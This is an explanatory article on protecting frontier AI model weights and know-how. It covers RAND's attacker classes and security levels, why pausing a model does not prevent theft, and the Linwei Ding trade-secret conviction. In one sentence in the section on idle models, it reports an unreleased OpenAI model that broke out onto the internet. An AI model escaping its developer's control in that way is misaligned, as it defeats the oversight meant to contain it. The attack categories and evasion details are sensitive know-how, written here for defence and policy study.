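# Information security at AI labs: theft, departing staff and the protection of models that are held back

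## What a lab has to protect, from whom, and how its security is graded

Information security at an AI lab means keeping the lab's models, and the knowledge of how to build them, from people who have no right to them. Those people range from hobbyist hackers to foreign intelligence services, and some work for the lab. The models at issue are mostly frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all build them. The concern used to be mainly commercial, but it now includes public safety, because a lab may decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and withholding it works only as long as nobody else can run it.

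Much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues that RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published in May 2024. The team interviewed 32 people: fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, and twelve others who were industry security experts, independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed published records of real attacks. The report's numbers are therefore collected expert judgements rather than measurements.

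### Weights, know-how and access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in one large file, terabytes in size for a frontier model, and a copy works as well as the original. The file holds the result of everything the lab spent on data, research and computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is far cheaper, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To use a stolen file, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts, which engineers fix before training), and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The cost of running the model grows with use, so a small group that wants it for its own purposes pays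 little, but a thief who wants to serve a whole country needs data centres.

The theft also removes the developer's control over the model. Filters and usage monitoring stay behind on the lab's servers, and whoever holds the weights can strip out the safeguards trained into the model and pass the result on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out. It also warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological lead this way. That is the worst case for a theft of weights alone, because the thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft. The thief can adapt it with further training but doesn't have the team that built it or the next version. The stolen copy loses value if the lab keeps improving its models.

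According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These statements are consistent if leaks are not counted as thefts. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

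Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to build a model, such as a more efficient training method or a better way of selecting data. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a casual chat. A thief who obtains one does not get a working model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the gain as the capacity to build frontier models, which can carry over from one generation of models to the next. To use that capacity, the thief needs the computing power, data and engineers to act on the insight. A training method could well be worth more than any one file of weights to a state with its own data centres and trained researchers, while a criminal gang could do little with it except sell it.

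An intruder gains less from access to a running model than from a copy of its weights. Someone with a stolen password can question the model and keep the answers, but the weights, filters and logs stay on the lab's machines, and the lab can close the account once it notices. An outsider can still use the answers to train another model, which copies some of the original's abilities without its weights. This is called distillation. Model extraction goes further and tries to reconstruct the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND's experts thought both were hard, with a 40 to 60 percent chance of success even for the most capable states, though they agreed that their estimates for attacks of this kind were very uncertain. RAND's study did not cover ordinary misuse of legitimate access.

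It concentrated on weights partly because they are the easiest of these assets to defend. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees have to know it. Weights are still difficult to secure when a lab sells access to its model, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours and the lab cannot disconnect the machines that hold it.

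### Five classes of attacker and nine kinds of attack

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind a single operation. The weakest class is an amateur with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The next is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with up to $10,000. The third is a group of about ten experienced professionals, such as a well-known criminal hacking group, with several months and up to $1 million. RAND puts insiders in this third class too. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal group but already has the access that the group would have to gain, and RAND judged that defending against either would cost about the same.

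The two remaining classes belong to states. A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency involves about 100 people, a year of work, up to $10 million and government powers such as the ability to intercept communications. The top cyber nations can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states involves 1,000 people, several years of work, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public, and even these states mount only a handful.

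RAND pairs these classes with 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing valid credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, in the machine-learning software or the model. The other four are unusual routes into data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people. Attackers are known to have used nearly all of these vectors in the real world.

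For every vector, the experts estimated each class's chance of success on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The table gives the highest score any vector in a category received.

| Category (number of vectors) | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal group or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
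|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
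| Supply chain attacks (3) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In RAND's example, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software on which a model runs, while the most capable state has a more than 80 percent chance. Scores across all 38 vectors also rise with the attacker's capability. Amateurs score the minimum on 28 of them, while a top-priority state operation scores the maximum on 20, including every vector in the human intelligence category. That category also has the largest increase between neighbouring classes, with the highest score rising from 1 for a lone professional to 4 for a criminal group. The score rises because groups of this size can bribe and threaten people.

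Each percentage is the chance that an attacker completes one step toward the weights, not the chance of stealing the model. The target is a hypothetical average technology company with only the basic protections that every such firm can buy. A real theft takes several steps. If an attacker needs three in a row and has an 80 percent chance at each, the chance of completing all three is about 51 percent, assuming that the steps are independent. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Five independent attempts at a step with a 20 percent chance will produce at least one success about two times in three, so a low score should not reassure a lab that faces hundreds of attackers a year.

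The experts had similar views on ordinary hacking and on the three weaker classes of attacker. They differed widely on physical, supply-chain and human routes and on what states can do, which are also the areas where the public record is thinnest. They came close to a consensus that insiders are a significant source of risk and that guarding against them deserves significant effort. RAND thought its scores might be too low, because unknown methods surely exist and because states reuse tools they have already paid for, so another attack costs them little.

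### Security levels 1 to 5

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level should stop its class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it. To place a measure, RAND identified the weakest class with more than a minimal chance of carrying out the attack that the measure guards against. The measure went into that class's level, subject to adjustment after further rounds with the experts.

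| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access only for those whose work requires it; a log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption whenever weights move; compulsory reviews by outside security firms |
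| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory during use; four independent layers of security |
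| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers of security |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for protection against a lab's own staff. SL2 means applying good professional practice without gaps, which many ordinary companies aim for. Its threat model excludes insiders, although RAND names them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights, monitors their access, and ensures that the failure of one control does not expose everything.

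From SL4 upwards, security starts to compete with the lab's other work. Labs can no longer trust general-purpose hardware at critical points, engineers may have to rebuild data centres, and researchers lose convenience and speed. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels: a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses that top level.

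A security level is a judgement about which attackers a lab could probably stop. When a lab claims SL3, it claims that a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee would probably fail. RAND's lists of measures, which it calls benchmarks, are its estimate of the minimum that such a claim requires, and it describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A lab can implement every measure and still overlook a route to the weights, such as a forgotten, badly protected copy that an attacker could steal however well the others are encrypted. A lab that lacks one of the measures may also reach the same protection by other means. RAND still preferred concrete lists to general principles because, when every organisation defines adequate security for itself, the definitions differ widely and outsiders cannot tell how much protection a promise of "strong security" implies.

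The benchmarks also support claims about the lower levels more firmly than claims about the higher ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some considered anything above the low tens insecure, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limiting the rate at which data can leave the system. Some thought this would be a very useful barrier that barely disrupted legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Two competent assessors with full access to a lab's systems could therefore disagree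 about whether it had reached SL4.

### What RAND asked labs to do first

In RAND's press release of 30 May 2024, the organisation named seven measures that frontier labs should take without waiting for the higher levels:

- Keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access. Many other controls depend on this one, since a lab cannot guard copies that it has lost track of.
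- Reduce the number of people with permission to reach the weights.
- Harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the model, so that ordinary use gives no opportunity to copy the file.
- Hire outside specialists to attack the lab's systems as a real adversary would, a practice that security professionals call red-teaming.
- Build defence in depth, with several layers of protection, so that one failure does not open the way to the weights.
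- Run an insider-threat programme.
- Adopt confidential computing.

According to the release, none of the seven measures was then in wide use, and labs could achieve all of them within a year. That was a harsh finding, because most of the measures, such as central storage, fewer permissions and outside testing, are familiar to any business that guards valuable data.

RAND's own summary of the study is more guarded than the press release. It lists eight priorities, including one the press release leaves out, a security plan focused on theft of the weights. It says that "most" are feasible within about a year if labs make them a priority. It also says that frontier labs had not yet put them in place "comprehensively", so some labs may have made partial efforts, which the press release does not mention. The experts overwhelmingly backed confidential computing as the next strategic step, but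 RAND considered it harder than the other priorities and not ready for production in mid-2024, so the one-year estimate is least certain there. RAND based the whole finding on interviews and published material, without inspecting any lab, and does not say which companies had done what.

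## Why holding a model back does not by itself keep it from others

RAND's recommendations apply to any frontier model, but they matter most for one that a lab withholds because it is dangerous. A decision not to release a model governs only the lab's own actions, and staff or selected partners may still use the model daily. If the lab also stops some or all of the training or internal use, the model is paused. Neither holding a model back nor pausing it changes who is able to steal it or build another like it.

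The argument has five steps:

1. A lab finds that a model is dangerous, for example because it can break into well-defended computer networks, and stops work on it.
2. The weights still exist, and they run just as well on someone else's machines.
3. The danger makes them worth more to a thief. An intelligence service would want a model that breaks into networks, and it cannot buy access while the lab withholds the model.
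4. The people who built the model know how to build another. Those who disagree with the decision, or lose interest in a stalled project, can take that knowledge to a rival or start a company.
5. The pause therefore protects the world only as long as the lab's security holds and its staff do not rebuild the work elsewhere.

A thief who copies the weights can have a working model within days. An engineer who leaves needs much longer to build one, but encryption cannot stop the engineer from using what they remember. The argument does not settle the empirical question of whether pauses drive people away.

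### Who has made the argument

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, describes what he calls the deployment problem. A developer may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or leave someone less careful to cause one by moving too slowly. A thief may be less careful, so Karnofsky wants developers to share safety techniques widely but keep dangerous code and weights to themselves. He doubts that commercial motives will produce enough protection, since a business needs reasonable security against hackers but not necessarily against states.

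Karnofsky went further in an interview that appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation from the careers nonprofit's podcast. He said there was "almost no story of the future going well" in which somebody evil steals the weights. But he sees value even in security that only delays a state by several months, because the lab may have a better model by the time the theft succeeds. A lab that has paused development is not building that better model, so it gains from the delay only if it uses the months for something else, such as safety research or preparing defences.

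A thief can cause harm without intending to. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on how to promote AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), recommends strong security around model weights so that reckless actors cannot steal and deploy unsafe systems. A lab may have paused a model because it behaves unpredictably, and a thief who does not know or care about this would run it anyway.

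Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to rivalry between states. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that the US lead over China provides time for safety. He thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin, and a lead of one or two months leaves none. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could use it to build better models and the lead would vanish. By his account, thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, and a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million. He argues that those secrets need protection years before the weights do, and could be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. These are his own estimates, and he wrote them to press for government help in protecting the labs.

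*AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, illustrates how a theft could undo a lab's lead, though it is not evidence that one will. OpenBrain, a fictional US company, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China steals Agent-2, one of the models used to speed up this research, and the theft intensifies the race between the two countries. The scenario's supplement, *Security Forecast*, rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets on separate scales, so a lab can score well on one and badly on the other. Some of the supplement's forecasts draw on anonymous polls of security professionals.

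Anthropic's argument about pausing does not depend on theft, because rivals can build their own models. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one lab could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which lab is in front. If a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, it could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify.

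The conclusion also suits Anthropic, which drew it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the essay and released two new models five days after it. A motive does not make the argument wrong, and others have reached a similar view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading US AI developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

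According to Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers would not pause even with proof that others had stopped, and they would gladly hire a paused lab's staff.

### What a small monthly risk adds up to

Suppose thieves have the same chance, *p*, of stealing a held-back model each month, independent of other months. The chance that the model has not been stolen after *n* months is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it has is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses two assumed values of *p* because there are no documented thefts of weights from which to estimate the real one.

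| Time held back | Chance of loss at 2 percent a month (assumed) | Chance of loss at 0.5 percent a month (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11 percent | 3 percent |
| 12 months | 22 percent | 6 percent |
| 24 months | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| 36 months | 52 percent | 17 percent |

If the chance that others obtain a held-back model is 2 percent a month, the chance over 24 months is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38 percent. A lab that cuts the monthly chance to 0.5 percent can hold the model about four times as long for the same total risk, since six months at 2 percent and 24 months at 0.5 percent both come to about 11 percent.

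Departing staff add to the risk that others will obtain the model. If the monthly chance of theft is 0.5 percent and, independently, the monthly chance that former employees rebuild the model elsewhere is 1 percent, the chance that at least one of these happens within 24 months is 1 − (0.995 × 0.99)^24, or about 30 percent. Protecting the weights perfectly would reduce that only to about 21 percent.

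The real chance of theft is unlikely to stay constant. It should fall as the lab moves the weights to better protected machines, and it may jump when the lab announces how dangerous the model is or when attackers get better tools. The months are not independent either. A state may spend a year preparing one operation, so the risk can be close to zero for eleven months and high in the twelfth. A flaw that would let a thief in this month will probably still be there next month. The lab may also never learn of the loss, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

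The formula also treats a theft as equally bad whenever it happens. For someone worried about a technological lead, a late theft does less harm than an early one. If rivals would build a comparable model within nine months anyway, only a theft in those nine months saves them time, and at 2 percent a month the chance of that is about 17 percent. Someone worried about misuse has less reason to discount a late theft, because the thief can still use the stolen model after better ones exist. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, told 80,000 Hours that if a model can do something terrible, it doesn't much matter to him that its developer has a more capable one a few months later.

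### Whether a model nobody uses is safe

A lab can guard an idle model more easily than one with millions of users, because it can encrypt the idle model and take it offline. Nova DasSarma, a security specialist whose interview is also in the 80,000 Hours compilation, highly recommends cold storage for models that a lab does not need at hand. She suggests an archive that takes several hours to restore a file and sets off an alarm if someone tries to restore one without telling the lab. The lab can also delete the weights.

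Before it can do either, the lab has to find every copy. Training produces a series of saved versions, and researchers make variants of the finished model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, lists variants without safeguards, variants trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour, and variants with extra ability in fields such as cyber security. The lab may never evaluate some of these for dangers. If it locks away the main model but overlooks a variant, it still has a dangerous file on its servers.

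Cold storage also stops the work that might end the pause, because a lab has to run a model, sometimes with the safeguards removed, to find out what is wrong with it or how to make it safe. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had taken down an unreleased model that broke out onto the internet, and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards. Strong protection slows research even when a model is not taken offline. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, warns that security good enough to stop states would slow safety research a lot, along with work on new capabilities.

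Deleting a model's weights leaves the training code, the data and the staff's knowledge. The lab could train the model again, and so could a rival that hired enough of its people. Retraining would also take less computing power as time passed. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. At that rate, training an equally capable model would take a tenth of the computing power after two years. Deleting the weights would also mean losing the model that the lab's researchers could have used to test a remedy.

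Labs go on using most of the models they hold back, so those models stay online. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, judge that stealing a model in internal use is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" than stealing a public one. That is plausible, since an internal model usually has fewer users and no public interface. But the judgement concerns only how hard the theft is, and it appears without data in a footnote explaining why the paper excludes outside hackers.

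Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets if labs keep the ones that speed up AI research to themselves. If a held-back model draws twice as many theft attempts, each with half the chance of success, the expected number of thefts stays the same. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls the theft of unreleased models "the real risk to U.S. national interests". Insiders, whom Delaney and colleagues treat as one of two main threats, already have access to models that are more capable than the public ones and sometimes lack their safeguards.

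### What a thief or a rival could do

A thief may lack the computing power to make much use of a stolen model. This hardly hinders someone who only wants to find a handful of unknown software flaws, but it slows down someone who wants to automate AI research. With a quarter of the lab's computing power, the thief would need two years to run experiments that take the lab six months. The Cipher Brief describes how the thief could reduce this disadvantage by distilling the stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model of its own.

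Good security can stop rivals from using theft to catch up sooner, but they may still catch up through their own research. The Cipher Brief, writing after DeepSeek's success, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind the United States. A two-year pause would outlast a lead of that size, however well the lab guarded its weights. Fudan University adds that thousands of startups, academic laboratories and open-source communities work on AI, so no pause agreement could cover all of them. Many of these lack the resources to train a frontier model, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls each year.

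Tight security can even make a joint pause harder. Anthropic's conditions for such a pause require each developer to verify that the others have stopped, and a lab that keeps all outsiders away from its machines cannot easily prove that it has stopped.

### Secure first, or do not build

People who accept that a held-back model can leak draw opposite conclusions. Some want labs to build the security first, so that models are protected during a later pause. Aschenbrenner argues that this takes years of lead time, and that a lab that neglects it would have to choose, at the point of greatest danger, between pressing ahead and letting China take the result, or waiting for the security work and risking its lead. Karnofsky, asked what a licence to train frontier models should require, chose minimum standards of information security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, whose author also worked on the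 Delaney paper, proposes starting with the riskiest internal models. It estimates that the labs are at about SL3 and recommends SL4, which means protection against standard state operations, for those models. Labs could test the stricter security on them before extending it to everything else.

Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company which tightens security sharply on its own will slow its research and its products, because fewer employees can reach the weights and contribute. If it skimps instead and hackers get in, the public may never find out, and the company then faces no direct penalty. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He would rather see every US lab work at 90 percent of its speed and keep the results than work at full speed and lose everything to theft. That is a reason for a government to impose security on all labs at once, but it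 gives a single lab little reason to slow down while its competitors carry on at full speed.

Money and motivation may not be enough to prevent theft. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter as an example, noting that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind it and that China still stole many of the plans.

Others conclude that a lab should not train a model it cannot guard. When Robert Wiblin put this to DasSarma, she agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason not to train them. But she expected their capabilities to tempt people into building them anyway, so she thought it important to work on defences. Nick Joseph of Anthropic said the company's safety policy might one day prevent it from training a model, though it would not insist on zero risk. If that happened, he hoped a clear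 and immediate danger would persuade governments and other companies to pause as well. Karnofsky said that not training "doesn't seem like much of a plan" unless everyone in the world agreed to it forever.

The same dispute followed Anthropic's essay of June 2026. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that a pause by one lab would accomplish little, but suggests that frontier developers might still act responsibly by stopping to investigate while alignment research and governance catch up. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects Anthropic's reasoning more directly, arguing that it ignores many of the effects a unilateral pause might have.

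The benefit of not training a model depends largely on how soon someone else would build a comparable one. If that is years away, there are no weights to steal in the meantime, and departing staff have less to take with them. If rivals are a few months behind, the lab's restraint delays such a model only by those months. The lab also has to decide before the training run, when it can only guess what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tries to allow for this by requiring extra security during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the "Critical" level, whether or not it plans a release. If the forecast is too low, the lab finds out only once it has the finished weights, when it can only guard or delete them.

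## Linwei Ding and the files taken from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google did not discover this until the end of 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, a more serious offence that involves a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August and in September sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts.

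Most of the public detail about Ding's conduct comes from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced a shorter indictment from March 2024. An indictment contains allegations that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution. The trial jury's verdict supports the central allegations, that Ding took the trade secrets and meant someone other than Google to profit from them, but it doesn't confirm every detail.

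### What he could see and what he copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of connected chips train and run AI models. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, work efficiently on these tasks. Google therefore authorised him to see confidential information about the centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

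Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022. According to prosecutors, he copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He continued at intervals until 2 May 2023.

The published totals differ because prosecutors counted different things at different times. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) counted more than 500 confidential files, and the superseding indictment counted more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, mentions only "more than two thousand pages" containing trade secrets. The two thousand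 pages are probably the documents behind the charges, since much of what a company marks as confidential is not a trade secret.

The superseding indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs: their internal specifications, the machines and systems built around them, and the software that divides work among many of them. Two more cover Google's custom GPU machines and the software that connects them. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Neither indictment accuses Ding of taking model weights.

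### His companies in China

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, began emailing Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for the company. In April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer.

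By the end of May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to the chips in a data centre. Google's version of that software was the subject of one of the four counts in the first indictment. In November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. The Wire China describes a slide from a presentation in which he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. Five days after the conference he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

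Prosecutors say Ding never told Google about either company. In December 2023 he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the schemes China's government uses to attract researchers from abroad. He wrote in the application that his product would help China bring its computing infrastructure up to the international level. An internal Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans for sales to government agencies and universities.

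### How Google noticed, and which controls worked

Around 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy of Google's information in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

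Google learned of Ding's conference appearance on about 29 December. It then cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found a year of uploads, the first made 19 months earlier. On the same day, investigators saw footage from the building's entrance of another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office.

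The logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the theft afterwards, but nobody acted on them while it was happening. According to the indictment, Google's data loss prevention system "monitored and logged certain data transfers", which is weaker than blocking them. Ding's use of Apple Notes helped him avoid immediate detection, but prosecutors did not explain exactly why, or why the December upload set off an alert when the earlier ones had not. A block on all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have applied regardless of what the files contained.

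Google also restricted the most sensitive information to employees whose duties related to it. But Ding, who worked on software for GPUs, obtained the internal specifications of the TPU and of the network card. His access seems to have been based on the broad subject of his work, data centres, rather than on what his own project required.

The rule on outside work depended on Ding's honesty. His contract barred him from employment that conflicted with Google's business, and Google told staff to report remote work from abroad. He spent five months in China and raised money for one company, then founded another, and the public record shows no check that caught this. Google had an automatic alert for an account that went online in one place while its owner's badge opened a door in another. The December badge scans should have been a good test of the alert if Ding was working online from China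 on those days, but prosecutors said the camera footage exposed the trick.

Google's most avoidable failure came after the alert, when it accepted a signed statement from Ding on 8 December and did not search his history for another three weeks. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after swearing that he no longer had any. A search on 8 December would have exposed him before that download, but it would not have undone the theft, because the files had been in his personal account for months.

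The indictment's account of Google's security warrants some caution. Information counts as a trade secret under federal law only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had to present Google's controls as reasonable and had no reason to list all the controls that were missing.

### Two federal offences

The first indictment charged four counts of theft of trade secrets. The second charged seven, one for each category, and added seven counts of economic espionage over the same material. Both offences require the same taking or copying, but they require different intent.

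| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the thief means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one; knowing that it would benefit is enough |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must know or intend that the owner will suffer | No such requirement |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

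Neither offence requires proof that anyone used the secrets, and economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have ordered the theft. Ding had asked for the economic espionage charges to be dismissed, arguing that no government had ordered it. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused because the statute contains no such condition.

Ding's lawyers argued in opening statements that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Their defence did not rest on denying that he had copied the files. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that the defence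 said in closing that he had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The espionage convictions failed because of timing. At trial, the government argued that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but its clearest evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the start, and that the download in December 2023 was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that they had never asked the jury to treat the download as a theft.

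In June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of espionage. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The Justice Department's press release on the verdict quotes an FBI official who called the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, a claim that no longer holds. Prosecutors can appeal this kind of acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions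 overturned, theft convictions stand*.

At sentencing on 1 September 2026, Chhabria added two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution to the prison term, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The usual sentencing range was zero to six months, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge exceeded it because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

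### What the case says about the theft of weights

Ding's method would not work on the weights of a frontier model, because nobody can paste a weights file into a notes application. The amount of data is also very different. At about 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to about 42 megabytes. Diagrams would make the PDF files larger, but a terabyte of weights would be more than 20,000 times the size of the text. A cap on how much data can leave the network, one of RAND's measures for its fourth security level, could stop a copy of the weights while letting all of Ding's uploads through.

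The Ding case is better evidence about the theft of documents and know-how, which many more employees need to see, than about the theft of model weights. It also shows how long an authorised employee with an undisclosed business abroad could go unnoticed at a company that logged file transfers, required two-factor login and had analysts looking for suspicious behaviour. A lab guarding weights faces the same kind of insider, although it has better technical means of preventing copying.

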